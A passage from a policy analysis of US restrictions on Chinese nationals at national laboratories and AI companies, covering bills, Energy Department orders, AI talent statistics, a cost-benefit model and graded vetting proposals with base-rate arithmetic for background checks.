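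The first argument supports hiring more investigators or approving fewer people. The other two are stronger, because no amount of money would fully solve the problems they describe. But the letter gives no example of a Chinese researcher who stole AI work from a laboratory, and it doesn't discuss what the laboratories would lose. The senators also leave it unclear whether they want to exclude green card holders. They count them as part of the problem, and the argument about pressure from Beijing applies to any Chinese citizen with family in China.

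The laboratories have a history of espionage. According to The Washington Times (2025), intelligence officials disclosed in the late 1990s that China had obtained secrets about at least seven American nuclear warheads. The best-known suspect of that period was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him. Lee was a US citizen, so a ban on foreign nationals would not have kept him out.

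### The rules already in force

Chinese citizens were already banned from part of the laboratory system when the senators wrote. In December 2024 Congress agreed to keep citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Biden administration had objected that summer, saying the sites already screened their visitors (ExchangeMonitor, *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too*, 2024). Congress did not adopt a version backed by Marco Rubio, then a senator, that would have covered all 17 laboratories (Ambrose, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, 2024).

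The ban took effect in April 2025, and Congress re-enacted it that December. *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, in the U.S. Code, still allows the department to admit green card holders, international nuclear inspectors and people taking part in certain official exchanges on nonproliferation and counterterrorism. To admit most other people from the four countries, the department must certify to Congress 30 days ahead that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified data.

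The other 14 laboratories vet people individually, and the department had made the process much slower just before the senators wrote. Under a December 2025 notice to users of Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, the vetting period for people from China and several other countries would rise from seven days to 45. They also now had to pass the check before arriving and could no longer host other foreigners (Young, 2025, *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals*).

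Wright has not adopted the ban. Eleven weeks after the letter, the Department of Energy issued a revised order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which keeps individual vetting. Each approval for a Chinese citizen lasts at most two years. If the work involves a technology on the department's restricted list, the local federal manager must first agree to pursue the request. The laboratory must then explain how it benefits the United States, counterintelligence staff carry out a deeper check, and an under secretary or a delegate decides. A Chinese citizen can't directly supervise an employee with a security clearance without a waiver from the department.

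According to Berkeley Lab (2026), the laboratory makes a conditional job offer, sends the case to the department and waits up to 60 days, with no way to speed up the review. Employees who pass must repeat the review every two years and can lose their jobs if they fail. Staff who work from home need approval too, and approval at one laboratory doesn't count at another.

The Energy Department's categories differ from those in export law. Berkeley Lab treats green card holders as foreign nationals and also considers where a person was born. The table shows how the rules apply to four people who want to work at a laboratory.

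| Person | Weapons laboratories | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Barred without a waiver certified to Congress | Review before starting |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Exempt under the statute, but the department's order does not repeat the exemption | Review before starting |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen | Not barred by citizenship, but subject to review | Review before starting, because of birthplace |
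| Chinese-born US citizen | No foreign-national restriction | No foreign-national restriction |

In a second letter on 23 June, published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), Senators Cotton and Lee complained that the department had not substantially reduced Chinese access. They cited about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. But that fiscal year ended in September 2025, before the longer vetting period, the first letter and the new order, so the figures can't show whether the stricter rules have worked.

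### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had not extended the ban to the other laboratories. Cotton and Lee introduced the GATE Act in March 2025 to do so, and Lee's office blames Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking it (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). A House version followed in August 2026 and went to the House science committee (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

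The House bill covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The energy secretary could admit someone if the benefits outweighed the risks to national and economic security, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reports that the bill would also withdraw access from people who already have it. Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department under secretary, recommended a similar policy to senators, with a ban by default and some exceptions, according to a South China Morning Post report by Han.

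Congress could get much the same result through the budget. ExecutiveGov reports that the House intelligence committee has approved a bill that would withhold intelligence funding from national laboratories unless they restrict access for people from countries of concern. A laboratory that depended on that funding might exclude Chinese staff even if no law required it to.

### The laboratories that test AI

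In November 2024 the government's AI testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up a task force on AI and national security that included ten Energy Department laboratories. Los Alamos had already agreed with OpenAI to study whether a model could help people with biological laboratory work. Oak Ridge, which is not a weapons laboratory, opened a Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers might exploit AI systems. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests models for nuclear weapons knowledge and can draw on all three weapons laboratories.

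A wider ban would change little for the most dangerous tests, because much nuclear testing is classified and the law already keeps most Chinese citizens without green cards out of the weapons laboratories. The ban would matter more at places like Oak Ridge, where staff also do open research on making AI systems harder to attack. The number of Chinese citizens doing this work there is not public, so nobody outside the department can say how many testers it would lose.

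The proposed ban would also limit access to computing power. Several of the open laboratories run supercomputers that university scientists can apply to use, often from their own offices. The current order exempts most of this use from the extra review for restricted technologies. The ban the senators requested covers information and technology as well as sites, so it would presumably stop a Chinese doctoral student in Michigan from running safety experiments on a supercomputer in Tennessee. Her American supervisor could keep the computer time but would need someone else to run the experiments.

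### Whether exclusion sends knowledge abroad

Opponents of bans argue that scientists the United States turns away may take their skills to a rival. Their favourite example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The government withdrew his security clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of being a communist, kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called this treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

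Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, was convicted under the China Initiative of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme. In 2025 he took a post at a graduate school in Shenzhen run by Tsinghua University. The government could hardly have ignored his crime, but his expertise still ended up in China.

Supporters of a ban reply that scientists who are allowed to work at the labs also take knowledge home. Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021 had returned to China to do research, some of it on military technology. Excluding them from the lab would have denied China whatever they learned at Los Alamos. Opponents can use the same number to argue for persuading more Chinese scientists to stay in the United States.

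The two sides are partly describing different people. A young researcher refused a first job takes home only their existing training, while someone dismissed after ten years also takes the experience gained in that time. Qian belongs to the second group. On this argument, the worst part of the House bill is the clause withdrawing access from current staff, because it could send away the people who know most about the laboratories. Barring only new applicants would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't address any current employee whom Beijing is already pressuring.

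Qian's case is also a poor guide to how much one scientist matters now. China had almost no rocket industry in 1955, but its AI companies already build some of the world's best models, so one more engineer would change less. The effect also depends on what the person knows. Methods for detecting when a model deceives its users would make Chinese systems safer too, and much of that work is published. An unpublished way to bypass a model's biological weapons safeguards would be far more harmful in the wrong hands, but only a researcher who has had access to it could pass it on.

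## How many researchers the rules exclude

Most published counts of AI researchers record where people were born or studied, while the rules depend on citizenship, immigration status and years of residence. Foreign-born or foreign-educated people made up about 70% of one group of leading researchers in the United States. At least a third of top AI authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China. Writers on immigration often quote such figures, but the figures don't measure how many people a ban would exclude.

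### What the best-known figures count

The 70% figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in 2023 by the research centre CSET. CSET took the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that rewards having many well-cited papers. The lists overlapped and contained 217 people in total. At least 152 of them (70%) were born abroad or had studied there, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

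CSET's definition covers anyone who went to high school or took any degree outside the United States, so an American with a master's from Oxford would qualify. By September 2022 most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and CSET thinks most of the foreign ones arrived before 2010. The figure is a fairly good guide to who built American AI research, but a poor guide to who now applies for jobs testing models.

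Other counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The think tank MacroPolo began this series with the 2019 conference and repeated it in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). After MacroPolo closed in 2025, two other organisations applied its method to that year's conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 authors. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

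| Source | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading US-based researchers, 2010–2021 | 70% born or educated abroad; 23% from China |
| MacroPolo | NeurIPS 2022 authors worldwide | 47% with a first degree from China |
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS 2025 authors worldwide | 57% with a first degree from China |
| The Economist | NeurIPS 2025 authors worldwide | About 50% with a first degree from China |
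| The Economist | NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions | About 35% with a first degree from China |

The two counts of the 2025 conference probably differ because they selected people differently. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), Carnegie used career histories that researchers had entered themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. Authors who fill in a complete history may not be typical of those who don't.

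Sources also disagree on whether American institutions have become more dependent on Chinese graduates since 2022. Chinese graduates made up nearly 40% of top researchers at US institutions that year, according to *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, a VnExpress report on MacroPolo's data. Carnegie found that the share then rose by four percentage points, but The Economist's figure of 35% suggests it fell slightly.

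### The claim that 72% work in the United States

Just Security gives two figures, both credited to MacroPolo, that don't fit this series. It reports that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated researchers now work at American institutions.

Both figures appear in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page that shares its title with MacroPolo's project but has no clear connection to the think tank's researchers. Its stated method is hard to believe because it lists about 9,000 accepted papers at three conferences but only 4,622 authors, although NeurIPS alone had more than four authors for every paper in 2025. The 38% figure would also mean that China's share fell sharply after 2022 and then jumped again within a year.

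The 72% is almost certainly wrong. Carnegie found that 69% of China-educated authors worked in China in 2025, and The Economist found 68%, so no more than about a third can have been in the United States. According to The Economist, about 32% of all authors worked for American organisations and 35% of those had Chinese first degrees, so roughly 11% of all authors were China-educated and working in the United States. Half of all authors were China-educated, so about 22% of that group worked in the United States.

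The share was much higher in 2019, at 56%, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Sheehan worked on the original MacroPolo study. The fall since 2019 matters for policy because someone who believes the 72% figure will think the United States can turn away many Chinese researchers and still have most of them.

China-educated researchers who were already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025. Ten had left for Chinese companies or universities and three for other countries. The decline comes mainly from people who never moved to the United States, and a rule that affects new arrivals would probably add to it.

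### Place of study, birthplace and citizenship

MacroPolo assigns researchers a nationality based on where they took their first degree. Brookings' *US Security and Immigration Policies Threaten Its AI Leadership* points out that this method counts Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora, as American because he went to Berkeley. Wang grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing. The same method would count an American who took a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese. MacroPolo describes 42% of top researchers in 2022 as "foreign nationals" working in another country, but its data show where people studied, not which passport they hold.

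Naturalisation widens the gap every year. A researcher from Shanghai who becomes a US citizen is still counted as Chinese in every later count. CSET cites a finding that about 74% of foreign-born graduates of leading American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once they were eligible. The 87 researchers who stayed had been in the country for at least six years by 2025, so many of them have probably applied.

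How soon a person's legal status changes depends partly on where they come from. In 2022, according to CSET, Chinese professionals waited about four years for a common type of employment-based green card, and Indians waited at least 11. Green card holders must usually wait five more years before applying for citizenship. A Chinese engineer who joined the queue in 2022 would therefore become a US person in about 2026 and could apply for citizenship in about 2031. An Indian engineer who joined that year would become a US person in 2033 at the earliest and could not apply for citizenship until at least 2038. A citizens-only rule may therefore exclude Indian engineers for longer than Chinese ones, although concern about espionage is mostly directed at China.

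Temporary visa holders earned 59% of American doctorates in computer science, according to Brookings' *Why China Is Winning in Tech and What the US Is Overlooking*. The figure covers all of computer science, not only AI, but it means that most new doctorate holders in computer science can't take a job at CAISSI when they graduate.

### What is known about safety staff

None of these counts separates people in safety roles from other AI researchers. NeurIPS authors include many people who work on making models faster or cheaper. Many company staff are missing, because the leading American companies publish little. The Economist adds that Chinese academics have a stronger incentive to present at the conference, since their universities often expect conference papers from candidates for promotion. Applying the 35% share to safety teams would therefore be a guess.

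Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public, so outsiders have to rely on partial data. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Some of them may have since left or received green cards. The figure also omits staff on other visas and does not show anyone's nationality or job. Still, it suggests that an order like the one in June could affect more than a handful of people at the company.

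The Economist found that 15% of 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. OpenAI's list includes marketing and design staff. By contrast, a leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as from China. Neither list gives citizenship.

Author lists and fellowship cohorts are poor sources for estimating how many AI safety researchers the rules exclude. An author list shows a person's employer but not their immigration status, and a cohort includes people who never take a job in the field. A survey could measure the effect of the rules only if it asked safety staff about their citizenship, green card status and years of residence, and whether their work involves controlled or classified material.

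### Four rules applied to 1,000 candidates

To see how the rules interact, suppose that 1,000 qualified people in the United States want safety jobs and that 35% of them are from China. The 35% is based on The Economist's figure for US institutions, and the other numbers are invented.

| Status | From China | From elsewhere, including the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | 100 | 350 | 450 |
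| Green card holder | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Visa holder | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that 200 of them have lived in the country for less than two years: 30 citizens who came back from abroad and 170 visa holders, 60 of whom are Chinese. If all 450 citizens applied for a security clearance, 90 would fail or give up during the wait, including 10 of the 30 who had just come back. Finally, suppose employers can't wait for an export licence, so they turn away every Chinese visa holder who needs one.

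The next table shows how many people each rule excludes by itself, and how many more it excludes if the job already requires a clearance.

| Rule | Excluded by this rule alone | Further people excluded if a clearance is already required |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | 640 | Not applicable |
| US citizens only | 550 | 0 |
| Two years of residence | 200 | 20 |
| Export licence for Chinese citizens | 150 | 0 |

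The four rules together exclude 660 of the 1,000 candidates and leave 340. The separate losses add up to 1,540 because some people fail more than one rule. A recently arrived Chinese visa holder fails all four, so dropping only the licence requirement would not make that person eligible. Anyone who wants to widen the pool needs to know which rule excludes people who pass the other three.

The citizens-only rule excludes 250 people from China and 300 from other countries, so a government that adopted it out of concern about China would lose more candidates from elsewhere. The licence requirement affects only 150 of the 350 people from China, since the rest have green cards or are citizens.

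Waiting also excludes more people than refusal does. At its 2020 refusal rate for Chinese nationals, BIS would refuse only one of the 150. The other 149 lose their chance because the employer needs someone sooner. Waiting can exclude even more people when a job requires a clearance. If an employer accepts only people who already hold a Top Secret clearance, as NIST did for two posts, and 40 of the 450 citizens have one, the employer excludes 960 of the 1,000 candidates.

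How much an employer loses depends on the number of jobs as well as the number of candidates. Suppose there are 20 jobs, and the rules exclude people regardless of ability, leaving 340 of 1,000 candidates eligible. To fill every job, the employer would have to go down to about the 59th best candidate instead of the 20th. If the 59th is nearly as good as the 20th, excluding two-thirds of the candidates does little harm.

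### When a rule is worth its cost

Axios' *U.S. needs more scientists from abroad to compete with China, study says* (2023) quotes a study that urged Congress to weigh restrictions against the opportunity cost of admitting fewer researchers. For a single job, that comparison needs three quantities:

- *q* is the extra chance that the excluded candidate, compared with the replacement, would steal something important while in the job.
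- *L* is the harm one such theft would do.
- *v* is the value of the work the employer loses because the replacement is less good, or because the job stays empty.

The rule is worthwhile if *q* × *L* is greater than *v*. If it changes the outcome for 100 jobs instead of one, both sides are 100 times as large and the answer stays the same. The number of researchers a rule excludes is therefore not in itself an argument for or against it.

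Suppose a replacement does work worth $1 million less over five years. The table shows how large the extra risk must be to justify excluding the first candidate.

| Harm from one theft | Extra risk at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The earlier example of a company with 500 Chinese employees used invented risks of one in 500 and one in 5,000, which differ by about one in 560. With that difference, exclusion would be worthwhile if a theft cost $1 billion but not if it cost $100 million, the value Dario Amodei put on some of AI's best secrets. Since nobody knows the true difference, in practice the result depends on how much harm a theft is assumed to cause, and people who think a stolen model could cause a catastrophe will favour exclusion even if the extra risk is tiny.

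Safety work complicates this, because it is supposed to prevent catastrophes too. Suppose a theft and an accident with a badly tested model would each cost $100 billion. If hiring a particular tester raises the chance of the theft by one in 50,000 and lowers the chance of the accident by the same amount, the two effects cancel out, and excluding the tester only loses the rest of their work. An estimate that assumes very high stakes for theft should assume the same stakes when valuing the tester.

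The result also varies between jobs at the same company. A researcher who studies published models has hardly any secrets to take, so *q* is close to zero and almost any loss of work makes exclusion a mistake. This reasoning doesn't apply to an engineer who can copy the weights of an unreleased model.

### Why a small field may lose more per person

The value of the lost work, *v*, is usually modest when there are plenty of good replacements, but rises quickly when there are few. Suppose only 25 people can do a certain kind of safety research and 20 employers each want to hire one. If the four rules exclude the same share as before, eight or nine of the 25 remain eligible and more than half of the jobs stay empty. An employer with an empty job loses the whole value of the work, whereas in a bigger field it would lose only the difference in value between two good candidates.

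Researchers in a small field may also duplicate less of each other's work. If ten teams are looking for the same fault in a model, losing one probably delays the discovery a little, but losing the only person looking could mean that nobody finds it before the model's release. This argument is strongest for rare skills and much weaker for ordinary software engineering on a safety team, where employers can hire from a far larger workforce.

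Small countries have the same problem. The UK has a small share of the world's AI talent, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, so a British institute that hired only British citizens would run out of specialists sooner than an American one that hired only Americans. For that reason alone, it makes sense that AISI is open to hiring foreigners for technical jobs.

Governments can reduce the loss by training more of their own citizens, but Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, warns that education reforms take years or decades to have their full effect.

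### The case for numbers and the case for security

Supporters of open hiring, such as Kraus (2025) in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, argue that policymakers are choosing where talented people live and work. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy but Who's Powering AI* (2025) goes further, describing a largely zero-sum contest in which every Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. On this view, the break-even condition should add China's gain to the loss from excluding someone.

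A single researcher's departure can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. No hiring rule is known to have driven him out, so his case does not show that a ban would cause researchers to leave.

But China probably gains less from each extra researcher than it used to. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China, according to The Economist. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which argues that China now produces frontier researchers who never trained or worked abroad. The study concludes that visa limits and export controls can no longer close America's talent gap with China.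 This weakens ITIF's zero-sum argument, because China can increasingly do without the people America turns away, but it doesn't make the United States any less dependent on foreign researchers.

Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, but argues that China is already so close behind that it would gain only a limited amount by copying. This is convincing for training methods that Chinese companies will soon work out anyway, but less so for the weights of a model unusually good at cyberattacks, because having them even a few months early could allow serious damage.

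Rehman gives the best case for putting security first. He argues that a few exceptional people have had a disproportionate effect on military technology, and that China and Russia coerce emigrants by threatening their families. If both are true, foreign intelligence services will try hardest to reach the researchers employers most want to hire, and *q* is highest where *v* is highest. The average risk across all Chinese employees would then understate the risk from the most talented.

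Rehman would give a green card to every foreign student who earns a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited American university, and he cites Qian Xuesen as a warning against exclusion. But he would require Chinese- and Russian-born AI scientists to go through a "draconian" naturalisation and clearance process before they could stay in the country or work for the government. A birthplace test could apply to all 350 people from China in the example, including the 100 who are already citizens, whereas the export rules affect 150.

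He also proposes letting a limited number of top researchers bring their extended families to the United States, so that Beijing or Moscow could no longer threaten those relatives. That would lower the risk of coercion without losing any researcher's work. However, elderly parents may not want to move, and the offer would not cover a less famous engineer with the same access.

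## Graded vetting as an alternative to nationality bans

Under graded vetting, the depth of a background check depends on how much harm an employee could do in the job, regardless of nationality. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute proposed it for AI companies in Just Security in July 2026, weeks after the government lifted its order against Anthropic. They want each company to write a technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology, and to vet people more thoroughly the more of it they can access. Most foreign staff, including most Chinese citizens, could then keep working on advanced models.

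### What goes into a technology control plan

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities already use technology control plans. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six elements that officials look for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A company that applies for a deemed-export licence has to attach its plan.

AI companies would need to adapt the information security part. In most industries, a record of who opened which file shows much of what a foreign employee could have learned. An internal AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so Khawam and Schnabel propose logging staff's questions and the model's answers.

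According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute asked public models from four American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. In at least one category, every model gave information that the institute and an ITAR specialist thought ITAR would probably control. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how serious it is.

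A plan lowers the risk of a violation but gives no immunity. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so a company can be liable without intending harm, possibly even when someone has tricked the model into answering.

### The three tiers

The proposal has three levels of checks.

| Tier | Staff | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Most employees | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people and organisations |
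| Middle | People who query unreleased models or run chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tests | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Highest | The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a judgment based on the government's clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

The US government grades its own jobs similarly. Under the eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, agencies put each national security position into one of three levels according to the damage its holder could do.

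Khawam and Schnabel expect most staff to need only the basic check, but that depends on whether a company's engineers use an unreleased model to write code. If they do, nearly all of them query it every day and belong in the middle tier. The company would then have to review the foreign contacts of most of its technical staff or define the tier more narrowly than the proposal does.

### The rule behind the middle tier

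The review of contacts comes from section 126.18 of ITAR, which the State Department wrote for companies abroad that receive American military technology. The department's earlier rules in effect made these companies collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. This conflicted with foreign human rights, privacy and labour laws, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011).

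*Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, in its current eCFR text, lets a foreign company share unclassified military technology with an employee from a third country if the employee has a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise, the employee must sign a non-disclosure agreement and the company must check for substantive contacts with restricted countries. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with their citizens, business ties, a home or a salary. The company must keep its screening records for five years.

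Khawam and Schnabel rely on the rule's statement that nationality alone does not bar anyone. They don't mention the second half of the same sentence, which is much worse for Chinese staff. If an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise.

A Chinese engineer who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. An AI company that copied the rule exactly would therefore presume that nearly all its Chinese employees were a risk, along with many Americans who have Chinese relatives. To achieve the proposal's aim, the company would have to drop the presumption and consider what each contact involves. Weekly calls to a parent are usually not a good reason to keep someone away from an unreleased model, whereas a salary from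 a Chinese competitor is.

Section 126.18 also applies only to employers abroad. A company in San Francisco can use the same vetting method, but a foreign employee who passes still needs a licence for anything that ITAR controls.

### The clearance guidelines and the SL5 draft

For the highest tier, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), the guidelines American officials use to decide who gets a security clearance. The guidelines took effect in June 2017, according to the Department of Energy. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a RAND summary by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists 13 subjects, including foreign ties, debts, drug use, dishonesty, outside jobs and misuse of computers. No single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. Officials consider the whole person, and it helps if the applicant has reported their foreign contacts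 or has much stronger ties to the United States. Several of the subjects, such as outside jobs and dishonesty, match what Linwei Ding did at Google.

The guidelines suit foreign applicants less well, because the government wrote them for a system that ordinarily clears only US citizens. They list holding another country's citizenship as a concern in itself, which would count against every foreign employee from the start. The rule that any doubt counts against the applicant is also harder to apply fairly in a private company, which has no intelligence files and may have some doubt about almost anybody who grew up in China. If it adopted that rule unchanged, it would probably reject many people it knew nothing bad about.

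The third model is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop operations by the most capable states, for example one with 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

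The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a private version of the government's long clearance questionnaire, which is far more than the basic check in the July proposal. Staff at level 3 and above must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 adds interviews with employees and their referees, and requires employees to give notice of travel. Level 5 is for the custodians of model weights, who also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at a time.

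Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also doubt that private vetting can be good enough against such states. A company cannot search intelligence records, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor its staff.

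### Three safety jobs

The table shows how the July proposal would apply to three jobs and what further problem a Chinese citizen on a work visa might have in each.

| Job | Tier | Further problem for the Chinese citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | Basic, middle or highest, depending on access | A licence, if BIS controls the weights |
| Biological-risk tester | Middle | Probable exclusion from tests meant to produce weapons-related answers |
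| Engineer with access to weights | Highest | A licence, if BIS controls the weights |

If the interpretability researcher works only on models whose weights anyone can download, the basic check is enough. For an unreleased model, the middle tier would be reasonable if her company gave her a tool that let her examine the weights on a server but not copy them. If she can copy them, she belongs in the highest tier.

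The SL5 draft is stricter because it treats interpretability as work that needs direct access to the weights, and confines it to the most isolated part of the company's network. The amount of vetting a researcher faces may therefore depend on whether someone has built a tool good enough to do the work without that access.

A Chinese biological-risk tester who passed the review of contacts could still lose the work. Khawam and Schnabel accept that the ITAR policy on Chinese nationals would probably keep the tester off tests meant to produce weapons-related answers.

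The engineer could do the most damage of the three and would face the deepest check. BIS has not enforced any general licence requirement for model weights, so a Chinese engineer who passed the check could legally guard them. However, a Chinese colleague could not legally ask the same model certain questions about nerve agents. Graded vetting cannot remove this inconsistency because the export rules create it.

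Vetting also does not replace a licence where the law requires one, and no exception covers Chinese nationals. BIS returns any application that names more than one person, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). A company with 30 Chinese employees in work that needs a licence would have to submit 30 applications and would normally have to file 30 reports a year on their immigration and job status. Khawam and Schnabel reply that a good plan would keep the number of such jobs small.

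### Why most people who fail a check would be innocent

Suppose a company vets 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, using a check that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. These rates are assumptions, since neither the July proposal nor the SL5 draft gives any, and a real background check is probably less accurate.

The check would flag about 50 of the 999 honest employees. It would also have a 90% chance of flagging the spy. About 98% of the people it flagged would therefore be innocent. The general formula is

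share of flagged people who are spies = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the proportion of spies among the staff, *s* is the proportion of spies the check catches, and *f* is the proportion of honest people it wrongly flags. When spies are rare, the result depends mostly on *f*.

| Honest people wrongly flagged (*f*) | Number flagged out of 999 | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
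|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |

Catching more spies hardly changes this. Even a check that caught every spy would raise the figure in the first row only to 2%.

The tiers reduce the number of people who go through the deep check. If only 50 of the 1,000 employees can reach the weights, the company would wrongly flag two or three people instead of 50. But the chance that a flagged person is a spy stays at 1.8% unless spies are more common among those 50. They may well be, since a foreign intelligence service would want people with access. If one in 100 people in the highest tier were a spy, the chance that a flagged person is one would rise to about 15%.

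If a vetting check gives a lot of weight to relatives in China, most of the honest people it flags will be of Chinese origin. A company that removed everyone who was flagged could end up with something close to a nationality ban and face discrimination claims.

### Repeated checks, split access and logs

One answer to the base-rate problem is for the company to give everyone it flagged a second check. If the second check had the same error rates, only two or three honest people would fail both, and about a quarter of those who failed both would be spies. But the company's chance of catching the spy would fall from 90% to 81%.

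This works only if the two checks produce different errors. An interviewer who flags people because of the same relatives that counted against them on the questionnaire will flag the same innocent people again.

Another reason to repeat checks over the years is to notice people who change after they are hired. Ding seems to have formed his plan about three years after joining Google. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), chairman Mark Warner criticised the government's old system of periodic paper-based reinvestigations, which dated from a time when cleared staff usually stayed for life. Government vetting has since moved towards continuous checks of records, and the July proposal would use them for the highest tier.

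But more checks also mean more mistakes. If a yearly check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each honest employee, regardless of earlier results, a company that dismissed people after one flag would lose about 23% of its honest staff over five years.

Split access reduces the need to identify spies. If copying the weights takes two people, and one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the chance that two people picked at random are both spies is one in a million. The real risk is higher, because an intelligence service can recruit two people and a spy can deceive an honest colleague. Split access does not protect secrets small enough to memorise. The SL5 draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which should work even if every other safeguard fails.

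Security experts seem to prefer technical protections of this sort. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere. Its agenda includes vetting adapted to AI companies, but the ten priorities the experts rated most important include tamper-resistant hardware for model weights and not vetting. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though not background checks.

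The third reply is to log what staff ask a model. Khawam and Schnabel argue that this deters misuse, helps detect violations and gives the company evidence if it has to report one. But somebody has to read the logs. Google had such evidence about Ding's uploads and didn't look at it for 19 months. Logs of a biological test would also contain the model's most dangerous answers, so the people who review them would need as much vetting as the testers, and perhaps an export licence.

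### The argument that only exclusion is safe

Supporters of a ban can accept all this and still object that vetting mainly covers a person's past. The Chinese government could approach an honest engineer, or her parents, the week after she passed. The eleven senators made a similar argument about the national laboratories. A trained agent will also have prepared a clean record, so vetting could catch far fewer than 90% of the people who matter most.

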